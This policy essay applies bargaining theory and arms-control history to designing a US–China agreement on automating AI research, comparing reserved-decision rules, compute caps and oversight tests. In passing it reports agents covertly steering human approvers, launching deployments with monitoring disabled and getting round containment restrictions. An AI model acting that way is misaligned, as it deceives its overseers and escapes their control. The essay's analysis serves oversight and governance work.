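Fearon's evidence consists of cases, which he admits can't isolate the effect of discounting. States often agree quickly on short tasks such as supporting a currency, while disputes over borders and constitutions can last for decades. In trade talks, the obstacle was usually disagreement over who would make the last concession. The key concessions in the Kennedy Round of 1967 came just before the American negotiators' legal authority ran out.

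His account of the early Cold War is closer to the present problem. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued against giving up the arms race for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output forever. An American official who expects export controls to widen the gap in compute has the same reason to wait today. A Chinese official who expects domestic chips to improve also has a reason to wait, and both can believe that delay will help their side.

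Once the states have a deal, they have to keep it. In Fearon's model a state with share *z* does so if

*r* × *D* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)],

where *D* is how long the other side takes to detect cheating and respond, *a* is the yearly value of cheating, and *c* is the yearly cost if cooperation collapses. Take *r* as 10%, *c* as 0.5 and *a* as 20, because secretly automating research might be worth far more than the agreement. A state with half of the benefit would keep its word if the other side could respond within six months. A state with a tenth of it would cheat unless the response came within about three and a half. Lopsided terms therefore need faster detection, which is a problem for metrics that depend on a laboratory's internal records.

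### Not knowing who will be ahead

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made a more hopeful argument about constitutions. People who choose a rule for the long term often can't tell which side of it they will be on, so they have reason to choose one that treats both sides reasonably. This weakens Fearon's point about lasting terms, because a government has less reason to fight for its preferred metric if it doesn't know which one will favour it in ten years.

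The choice between a level cap, which lets the follower draw level, and a rate cap, which preserves the leader's 8 points, shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the American government thinks its laboratory has a 90% chance of leading when the cap begins. A rate cap then gives it an expected lead of 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 8 = 6.4 points, which is worth fighting for. At 60%, the expected lead is only 1.6 points, and it comes with a 40% chance of trailing by 8. A cautious government might then prefer the level cap. (Caution could also lead it to reject both. Fearon notes that very risk-averse states might prefer no deal to any uncertain division of the gains.)

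Both governments know that American models are ahead at present, so uncertainty about which country leads can't help them agree on either cap. They could agree now on a cap that starts in several years, when the order is less certain, but fully automated research might have arrived by then.

The labour ratio looks more promising because outsiders don't know the staffing figures that determine which laboratory's ratio is higher. However, each government could ask its own laboratories for their figures before signing. It would then know its own position but not its rival's, which encourages bluffing more than fairness. Buchanan and Tullock's argument requires uncertainty about the future, but the uncertainty here is mostly about facts that one side can look up.

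### Battleships, 1922

The main clause of the Washington Naval Treaty set unequal limits on its signatories' fleets. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, stop building new ones for ten years, and fix their fleets in proportion to existing strength. The treaty they signed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000 (60% of the American limit), and France and Italy 175,000 each.

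Japan's naval experts wanted 70%, and much of the argument was about what counted as existing strength. The Americans counted unfinished ships in proportion to how complete they were, which suited them because they had a large fleet under construction. The Japanese delegation contested this method and refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans had listed as incomplete. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and in return the Americans finished two more battleships and the British built two. The treaty also had to define tonnage, and its "standard displacement" left out fuel, which helped navies that had to cross oceans.

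American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams during the talks and knew that Japan would settle for 60% if pressed. Japan's minimum terms were therefore no longer private information in Fearon's sense, and Hughes could safely hold out.

Japan could accept 60% because of a concession on bases, which made it safer without giving it more ships. The United States agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines or Guam, Britain accepted a similar restriction on Hong Kong, and Japan accepted one on several of its own islands. A fleet coming from Hawaii would have had no strong base near Japan, so a smaller Japanese navy could still defend its home waters. Giving Lab B more chips would be different, because it would increase what the agreement is supposed to limit. A closer equivalent would be something that made Lab A's lead less threatening to China, such as credible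 limits on using Lab A's AI for cyberattacks, though these would be harder to verify than limits on naval bases.

The treaty's limits on capital ships held for about fourteen years. Countries competed over cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the total number. A limit on pretraining loss might similarly push laboratories towards reinforcement learning. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and gave Japan nearly 70% of the American tonnage across those classes, including equality in submarines. Many Japanese naval officers still found the ratios humiliating. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, demanded equality at the next conference, and walked out when the others refused. The limits ended in December 1936.

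The exit clause probably made the ratio easier to accept in 1922, but it didn't make the ratio seem fair, and Japan's ambitions had grown by the 1930s. The other powers still had time to react, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could watch. A laboratory that left an agreement on automation could assign idle chips to agents the same day, which would leave its rivals much less time to respond.

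### Missiles and bombers

During the Cold War, which side appeared to be ahead depended on what was counted. By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, reconnaissance satellites had made it possible to count missile launchers from space. According to Fearon, the main obstacles to an agreement were then the limits on missile defences and, above all, which missiles to count and at what relative levels, while enforcement was a smaller problem.

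The interim agreement of May 1972 froze launchers at unequal totals:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 |
| **Total** | **1,710** | **2,358** |

The Soviet Union could therefore have 38% more launchers. President Nixon could accept that because the agreement left out areas where the United States led. American missiles had begun to carry several warheads each, the United States had about three times as many heavy bombers, and Soviet negotiators had failed to get the agreement to cover American aircraft based in Europe. The United States had more than twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

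The agreement was also due to expire after five years. A separate treaty, signed on the same day, had no end date and set the same limits on both countries' missile defences. Fearon's theory would predict roughly this pattern, with unequal terms in the temporary agreement and equal terms in the permanent treaty. However, missile defences were also easier to equalise because neither side had built many.

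The unequal totals were hard to defend in the United States. Senator Henry Jackson argued that they left the country behind, and in September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 for his amendment, which asked that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two countries' leaders agreed on 2,400 missiles and bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Fearon suggests that repeated talks create precedents that help settle later disputes, and equal ceilings became such a precedent. But the equality depended on more exclusions. The Soviet Union kept 308 very large missiles with no American counterpart, and American aircraft in Europe still didn't count. The two countries signed the resulting treaty, SALT II, in 1979, but the Senate never approved it.

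Any metric with a visible total could provoke the kind of objection that led to Jackson's amendment. If a proportional cap left Lab A with 15 units of agent compute and Lab B with 1.5, its supporters might be able to defend it with a long explanation of offsets, but a Chinese critic could attack it just by citing the two numbers.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks, put the compromise into the counting rules. Each side could have up to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads. A bomber armed only with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, so a hundred bombers with sixteen bombs each would have counted as 100 warheads instead of 1,600. An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles usually counted as ten warheads, though it could carry up to twenty missiles, and a Soviet one usually counted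 as eight, though it could carry up to sixteen.

The discount for bombers favoured the United States, which relied on them more, but it could also be justified without reference to nationality. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and have to get past air defences, so they are poor weapons for a surprise attack. A discount for AI would need a similar justification. Counting an agent on a slow chip as less than one on a fast chip might qualify, since it does less research per hour. But while a bomber stays slow for decades, the amount of research an agent does per hour changes with every new model, so the two governments would have to keep renegotiating the discount.

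### Carbon and output

China and the United States have already made climate commitments in different units. In the 1990s, they disagreed about whether China should have an emissions limit at all. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for rich countries only. A few months before it was adopted, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any such treaty unless it also set commitments for developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

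Before the Copenhagen summit of 2009, each government announced a target for 2020 compared with 2005. The United States offered a cut of about 17% in its total emissions. China offered to reduce carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by 40–45%. These are very different promises:

change in total emissions = change in output × change in emissions per unit of output.

If China's economy tripled in size and its emissions per unit of output fell by 45%, it could keep its promise while emitting 65% more in total (3 × 0.55 = 1.65). American critics objected to this, and Chinese officials replied that the average American emitted far more than the average Chinese person and that rich countries had produced most of the carbon already in the air. Each country's share of the burden depends on whether it is based on total emissions, emissions per person, emissions per unit of output or past emissions.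 With labour ratios, it similarly depends on whether they are calculated for laboratories or for countries.

The two governments never agreed on which unit was right. In a joint announcement in Beijing in November 2014, the United States said it would cut total emissions by 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025. China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and that non-fossil sources would supply around 20% of its energy by then. China moved some way towards a target for total emissions by naming a peak year, but it didn't say how high the peak would be. The announcement helped make the Paris Agreement possible a year later.

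Because the two countries used different measures for their climate promises, neither government had to accept the other's idea of fairness. This also made the promises hard to compare and left each country free to drop its own. China reported that it had cut emissions per unit of output by 48%, beating its 2020 target. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and gave notice of withdrawal again in January 2025.

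An AI agreement modelled on climate pledges might limit agent compute in the United States and the labour ratio in China, so neither side would have to concede that its own metric was unfair. But climate damage depends on everyone's total emissions over decades, and a country doesn't gain the power to coerce others by emitting more than it promised. If the fear is that one laboratory will automate its research first and extend its lead, neither government could tell from two promises in different units whether the other country was about to do so.

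### Why AI is a harder case

Expiry dates helped in 1922 and 1972, but those agreements ran for years, five in the case of SALT I. If efficiency gains tripled the number of agent-workdays per unit of compute every year, a fixed compute cap would allow about 240 times as many agent-workdays after five years as at the start. OpenAI's labour ratio nearly doubled in about two months. An AI agreement would therefore probably need new terms every few months. Fearon's theory implies that short deals are easier to settle, but SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. The two governments would need a standing procedure for changing the numbers, and because that procedure would itself be long-lasting, they would have reason to bargain hard over it.

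A worse problem is that AI research is hard to observe from outside. Satellites could count silos without anyone entering Soviet territory. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed, and often identical, that inspectors would need access to both economic and military secrets. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the same objection to inspections in the early 1960s when, according to Fearon, he told the American envoy Averell Harriman that a mouse in a room with cheese will always go for the cheese. The first major US-Soviet success, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, worked partly because each country could detect the other's explosions from a distance. Agents running inside a data centre leave no comparable trace, and the metrics fairest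 to both the United States and China may also require the most intrusive inspection.

The ships and missiles also belonged to the governments that gave them up. Frontier AI belongs mostly to companies, some of which have shareholders who invested expecting growth. The nearest precedent is climate policy, since private firms own most American power stations, and it isn't encouraging. President Obama's main rule for cutting power station emissions never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and the next administration repealed it. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask whether an American promise about Lab A would survive a lawsuit or an election.

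Vaynman and Volpe think companies might cooperate anyway. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and firms that enforces common standards for telling military AI from civilian AI, and they expect companies to join to get government contracts and access to markets. Those incentives may be too weak to persuade companies to limit research automation. A company that agrees to automate less of its research gives up some of the improvement in its next model, which is a bigger sacrifice than labelling a military product.

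## Which definitions could both governments regard as neutral?

People can mean three things when they call a rule neutral. The rule may have the same wording for both countries, such as a cap of 5 units of agent compute for every laboratory. It may have equal effects, for instance by slowing each country's research by a tenth, which would probably require a different cap for each country. Or both governments may accept it, as Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 in return for limits on American bases. The 5-unit cap is neutral only in its wording, since it would cut Lab A's agent compute by more than half and let Lab B's grow fourfold.

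Equal effects are a poor goal for negotiators, who would first have to agree on which effect to equalise. A more modest aim is a definition under which neither government can tell in advance that it will lose. The trouble with the single metrics suggests four tests for one:

1. **Size and accounting.** The result shouldn't change because a laboratory is bigger, pays higher salaries or moves staff to a subsidiary.
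2. **Leader and follower.** The rule shouldn't automatically widen the gap between the two countries or close it.
3. **Change.** The rule should still make sense after chips become more efficient or the other country takes the lead.
4. **Secrecy.** An inspector should be able to check compliance without learning how to build a better model.

These tests have no official standing, and a government could reject a definition that passed all four.

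### Decisions reserved for people

Pistillo and colleagues call the point at which AI research becomes fully automated "complete handoff". If this were the threshold, a laboratory could stay below it by having one person review one file a week. A rule on reserved decisions closes this loophole by listing decisions that only people may make. A laboratory breaks the rule as soon as an agent makes one of them, however much other work people still do.

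Candidates for the list include approving a costly pretraining run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening oversight of agents, and choosing which version of a model to develop further. Companies have not settled on a list. Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't said which.

Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed on something close to this. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, requires "explicit human approval and assistance" before an AI system may copy or improve itself. The signatories listed on *international dialogues on ai safety* include the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University, and Geoffrey Hinton. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists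 presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, whose enthusiastic response is encouraging but not binding.

The scientists' wording is stricter than a list of reserved decisions. "Assistance" requires people to take part in the work as well as approve it. The ban on copying covers exact copies, so read literally, it would prohibit an agent from starting another instance of itself, which agents at OpenAI already do. The ban also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability. That second provision matters most for research automation, and the two governments could keep it and drop the rest.

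The idea also fits statements by Chinese officials collected in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, described a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that includes recursive self-improvement, and warned that it might exceed human control. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted mankind to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI chose these statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, and none of them proposes a list of decisions. But a rule about who decides is much closer to what they say than a limit on the labour ratio would be.

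Of the five designs, this one depends least on lab size. Suppose Lab A makes 200 listed decisions a year and Lab B makes 20, and each decision takes 40 hours of senior staff time to review properly. Lab A then needs about four full-time reviewers out of 2,000 researchers, and Lab B needs less than half of one out of 300. Both labs could easily spare that time. Salaries, chip prices, subsidies and the employment of data labellers don't affect the result.

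Laboratory size still matters when a definition refers to "large" training runs. If agents need approval for any run above 1 unit of compute, Lab B's agents can use up to a tenth of their laboratory's research compute on one run without approval, but Lab A's can use only a hundredth. If the limit is 1% of each laboratory's research compute, Lab A's agents can launch runs ten times as big as Lab B's without approval. Negotiators could avoid some of this problem by defining decisions by their consequences. For example, choosing which version of a model to build on is the same decision at both laboratories, whatever the model cost to train.

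The rule sets no limit on capability or speed, so at first it favours neither the leader nor the follower. That changes as agents get faster. Suppose a project needs three days of human decisions. If agents do the rest in 30 days, the decisions make the project a tenth longer, but if better agents do the rest in three days, the decisions double its length. The laboratory with the better agents therefore loses proportionally more speed, although it still finishes far sooner.

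The rule protects human control of AI research, but it would do little to reassure a government that mainly fears losing the race to the other country. Lab A could run ten times as many agents and double its pace while humans still made every listed decision.

### When approval becomes a formality

The rule is useless if people approve whatever the agents propose. Chan and colleagues warn that human approval could be perfunctory and that companies might grant exceptions easily. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which people chose the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favour 86% of the time. They would sometimes have chosen it anyway, but only about 50% of the time if each choice had been between two equally good options.

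Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to read, reviewing them at that rate would take about two years. A list of decisions reserved for people therefore has to be short enough for them to think about each one.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear. As a partial answer, it says developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and shouldn't let AI systems judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. An approver who signed off on a training run but couldn't explain why it was safe would fail that standard.

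Pistillo and colleagues suggest inserting deliberately flawed proposals among the real ones and measuring the share that the human approvers override. American airport security similarly projects fictitious weapons onto X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. The approvers' scores would probably overstate how well they usually catch flaws, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

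A small laboratory is harder to test this way because it makes fewer decisions. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. Approvers who catch only half of the flaws would pass a test of five flawed proposals about 19% of the time, but would almost never pass a test of fifty. Approvers who catch 90% would fail the short test about 8% of the time and the long one about 1%. If inspectors planted flawed proposals in the same proportion at both laboratories, they would learn much less about Lab B. To learn as much about both, they would have to plant the same number at each, which could mean that Lab B decides on more fake proposals than real ones.

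The fake proposals also have to be good enough to fool an expert at Lab A, so whoever writes them would need to know what the lab is working on and which mistakes are plausible there. A Chinese inspector couldn't write them without learning some of the lab's secrets, so each country would probably have to test its own companies and let the other examine the method.

The formality objection is therefore serious, but it doesn't rule out this design. The other designs also rely on people to report honestly, and most have no test of whether they do.

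### Compute that agents may spend on their own

Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring how much compute agents may allocate to experiments at their own discretion. This is separate from agent compute, which runs the agents. Lab A's agents run on 12 units, leaving 88 for training and experiments. An agreement could let agents use some of those 88 units freely and require a person to approve the rest.

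A fixed allowance of 4 units would cover 4.5% of Lab A's remaining compute and 45% of Lab B's 8.8 units. If agents proposed all the experiments, each of Lab A's researchers would have to approve 2.6 times as much compute as each of Lab B's. Allowing both labs 10% of their remaining compute would reduce that ratio to 1.5, but Lab A's agents could then do ten times as much unapproved research as Lab B's. Any compute cap involves the same choice between a fixed and a proportional limit.

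Reaching this limit restricts a laboratory less than reaching a cap on agent compute, though, because the laboratory can keep all its experiments and only needs a person to look at them. If the limit applied to each experiment instead of the total, agents could get round it by splitting a big experiment into many small ones. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore count what agents can use together if they can coordinate.

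The allowance would probably work best in a rule on reserved decisions, where it would define a "large" experiment. Governments could also monitor changes in it. A laboratory that raised its agents' allowance from 1% to 30% in six months would be handing them the direction of its research, even if no agent had yet made a forbidden decision.

Companies have their own reasons to keep the necessary records. Clymer and colleagues want companies to be able to detect agents that misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. But the records may miss the worst cases. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

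### A trigger that needs two unlike metrics

Chan and colleagues advise reading metrics together. An agreement could apply this advice by calling for a response only when a laboratory crosses thresholds on two metrics that measure different things.

Suppose the trigger requires both that AI leads more than half of a laboratory's research hours and that the laboratory's pace has doubled. AI leads 65% of the hours at Lab B, largely because the lab spends its time reproducing published methods, but the lab's pace hasn't changed. Lab A has doubled its pace, with AI leading 40% of the hours. Neither lab sets off the trigger. This seems right for Lab B but may be a mistake for Lab A, because AI could be the reason for its faster pace.

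To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that each of the two metrics wrongly flags 20% of compliant laboratories and misses 20% of violators, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Innocent laboratory accused | Guilty laboratory missed |
|---|---|---|
| One metric alone | 20% | 20% |
| Both metrics must cross | 4% | 36% |
| Either metric is enough | 36% | 4% |

The two governments could use both kinds of trigger. Crossing either threshold might lead to a private consultation, where a false alarm does little harm, while a penalty would require crossing both. The figures depend on the two metrics being independent, which is hard to achieve if both come from the same company's logs.

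Clymer and colleagues describe a threshold with more conditions. A laboratory reaches it when its agents could rapidly (for example, within a year) improve AI to catastrophic capabilities, using less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. The limits on compute and people exclude progress that depends mainly on enormous resources, which makes the definition fairer between rich and poor laboratories. But the definition depends on what agents *could* do, and two governments that distrust each other would struggle to agree on that before the agents had done it.

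Requiring a lab to meet both thresholds also makes evasion easier, because the lab only has to manipulate whichever metric is easier to keep down. Lab A could let its pace triple but keep its task share below 50% by moving some of its work to a parent company. Inspectors also need access to two sets of records.

### Each laboratory against its own baseline

Another way to remove the effect of size is to compare each laboratory with its own starting point. If each may double its labour ratio from its level on the day of signing, Lab A can go from 6 to 12 and Lab B from 4 to 8. Both could publish an index that starts at 100, so their rivals would see the change without seeing how many chips or people they had.

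The problem is the starting date, because Lab B could raise its limit from 8 to 16 by doubling its agents in the months before signing. Negotiations would therefore give both laboratories a reason to automate as fast as possible, and the one with spare chips could automate more. An earlier date would prevent this, but only if reliable records existed for it.

Clymer and colleagues use a different internal measure, which compares agents with the laboratory's own staff. They say agents "automate most internal research and engineering" when a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This definition requires no list of tasks and no data from a rival.

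It turns out to be the labour ratio in disguise. Let *v* be the value of an agent-workday, measured in human workdays, and suppose that people and agents can simply replace one another. Giving up the agents costs *v* × agent-workdays, and laying off half of the staff costs half of the human workdays. The laboratory therefore crosses the threshold when

*v* × labour ratio > 0.5.

Lab A, with a ratio of 6, crosses the threshold once an agent-workday is worth about 8% of a human one. Lab B, with a ratio of 4, crosses at 12.5%. Making either laboratory ten times bigger would not change these percentages, so the definition passes the test of size in the narrow sense. But it still depends on compute per researcher, as the labour ratio does. Both percentages would double if half of the agents would stop working when their supervisors left. The definition also depends on *v*, which nobody can observe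 without removing the agents or dismissing half of the staff. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action, and that seems the right use for this one.

### Separate limits in one package

The two governments could also agree on a different rule for each country, as they did with their climate targets. Suppose Lab A accepts a cap of 15 units of agent compute and Lab B accepts a labour ratio of no more than 5. Each could then increase its agent-workdays by a quarter, Lab A to 15,000 a day and Lab B to 1,500, so the agreement would look balanced when signed.

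Then efficiency gains triple the number of agent-workdays per unit of compute. Lab A's cap now allows 45,000 agent-workdays a day, while Lab B is still limited to 1,500 unless it hires more people. Limits in different units diverge whenever technology changes, which in AI could happen within months. Writing both limits in agent-workdays would prevent this, but then the agreement would openly allow the American laboratory ten times as many as the Chinese one.

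A package has an advantage over the other designs because it can include terms unrelated to automation. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security and strategy, argues that the main obstacles to cooperation on AI are political rather than technical. It calls for a pause in new sanctions and technology restrictions before the talks. Washington could offer this restraint in return for a limit that Beijing disliked. Research automation may have to come later, because the commentary predicts early results on preventing the misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks, and the scientists' dialogues have moved in the same direction. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes their fifth meeting, which concentrated on AI-enabled attacks.

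The five designs do very differently on the four tests:

| Design | Size and accounting | Leader and follower | Change | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions | Mostly passes, if "large" has a definition | Costs the leader more as agents speed up | Passes | Needs agents' logs, but few research details |
| Agents' own experiment compute | Fails | Depends on a fixed or proportional limit | Needs revision | Exposes how a laboratory uses compute |
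| Two unlike metrics | Can offset opposite biases | Can offset opposite biases | Depends on the pair | Needs two sets of records |
| Own baseline | Removes size, not accounting tricks | Favours whoever automated before signing | Ages quickly | Can hide absolute figures from the public |
| National package | Open to negotiation | Open to negotiation | Fails without regular revision | Depends on the metrics |

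### Limiting training and research directly

All five designs try to distinguish research by AI from research by people. Governments could avoid having to make that distinction by limiting training and research regardless of who does it. The fullest draft of such a deal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI.

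The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve a run in writing before it starts. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year and a limit on training alone would soon do little to restrict capability.

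The draft does not use headcounts, salaries or task shares, so it does well on size and accounting. It would stop frontier training in both countries. Training DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, already took about three times the compute the draft permits.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks. But people could keep using existing models, so this draft would preserve the current gap while preventing the United States from extending it and China from closing it. Lab A would still have its model with a score of 100 and Lab B its model with 92, and Lab B couldn't train a better one because the limit is below what both labs have already done. Lab A would also still have ten times as many chips for running its model. A level cap at 100, by contrast, would let Lab B catch up.

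The rules on hardware are just as uneven. The draft restricts research into more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them, which would preserve Nvidia's advantage over Huawei. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both governments, so Washington could block them. But sales of finished AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, almost the reverse of current American policy. China could buy far more chips but would have little prospect of learning to make equally good ones. The Chinese government might accept this if it wanted to use AI soon, but would not if it wanted independence from American technology.

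The draft was also written for the AI models of 2025. Scher and colleagues thought it was much easier to verify that nobody was training a new model than that existing models weren't doing dangerous research. They could concentrate on training because the models of the time didn't seem capable of advancing AI much on their own. They wrote that if AI could substantially automate its own development, an agreement would have to control the running of models too. By August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's measured research. An agreement signed now would probably need to monitor what agents do inside data centres, which would bring back much of the measurement problem that the draft avoids.

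Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a halt doesn't exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency.

### Who would measure, and who would reveal more?

Each country could measure its own laboratories. Clymer and colleagues want developers to report emerging catastrophic risks to their home governments. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have developers show their domestic authorities that their systems won't cross red lines, while an international body could set standards for verification. Pistillo and colleagues want CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, to write reporting rules on handoff. TC260 could do the same in China. Research records would stay in the country that produced them, but each government would have to trust the other's regulator, even though the other country would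 gain from cheating.

Scher and colleagues predict that the United States and China will each assume the other is hiding chips. Their draft therefore lets each country verify the other's compliance for itself, through inspectors at data centres, interviews with researchers and surprise inspections.

Even if inspections were identical, American laboratories would have more to lose from them, because a follower can use leaked research methods to catch up. In the earlier example, Lab B closes 5% of the gap each month by copying, which is just enough to keep it 8 points behind. If leaks from inspections raised that to 10%, the gap would shrink towards 4 points with no change at Lab A. Lab A's inspectors would learn much less of value from Lab B.

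China has more to lose than the United States from a register of chips, because it could expose smuggled hardware. The draft agreement requires each country to declare the location, type and quantity of its chips, with serial numbers where available, within 120 days and to update the list at least every 90 days. The register would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, but the country with fewer large sites might disagree.

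The paper's draft agreement allows lighter inspections at sensitive facilities, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies. The paper acknowledges that different treatment could make the agreement look unfair. Each government would also have a reason to classify its best laboratory as sensitive.

How much an inspector needs to see depends on the definition. Chan and colleagues rate information about AI's role in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive, because it reveals a company's strategy, but they rate a general summary of what agents may do without approval as less sensitive. For a rule on reserved decisions, an inspector mostly needs to know whether a person approved a training run before it started, not what the run was for. A data centre's scheduling software could refuse to start any large run without a named person's signature, and inspectors could then test that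 control instead of reading the research. The control would need constant testing, because agents have already got round restrictions meant to contain them. It also wouldn't cover undeclared data centres.
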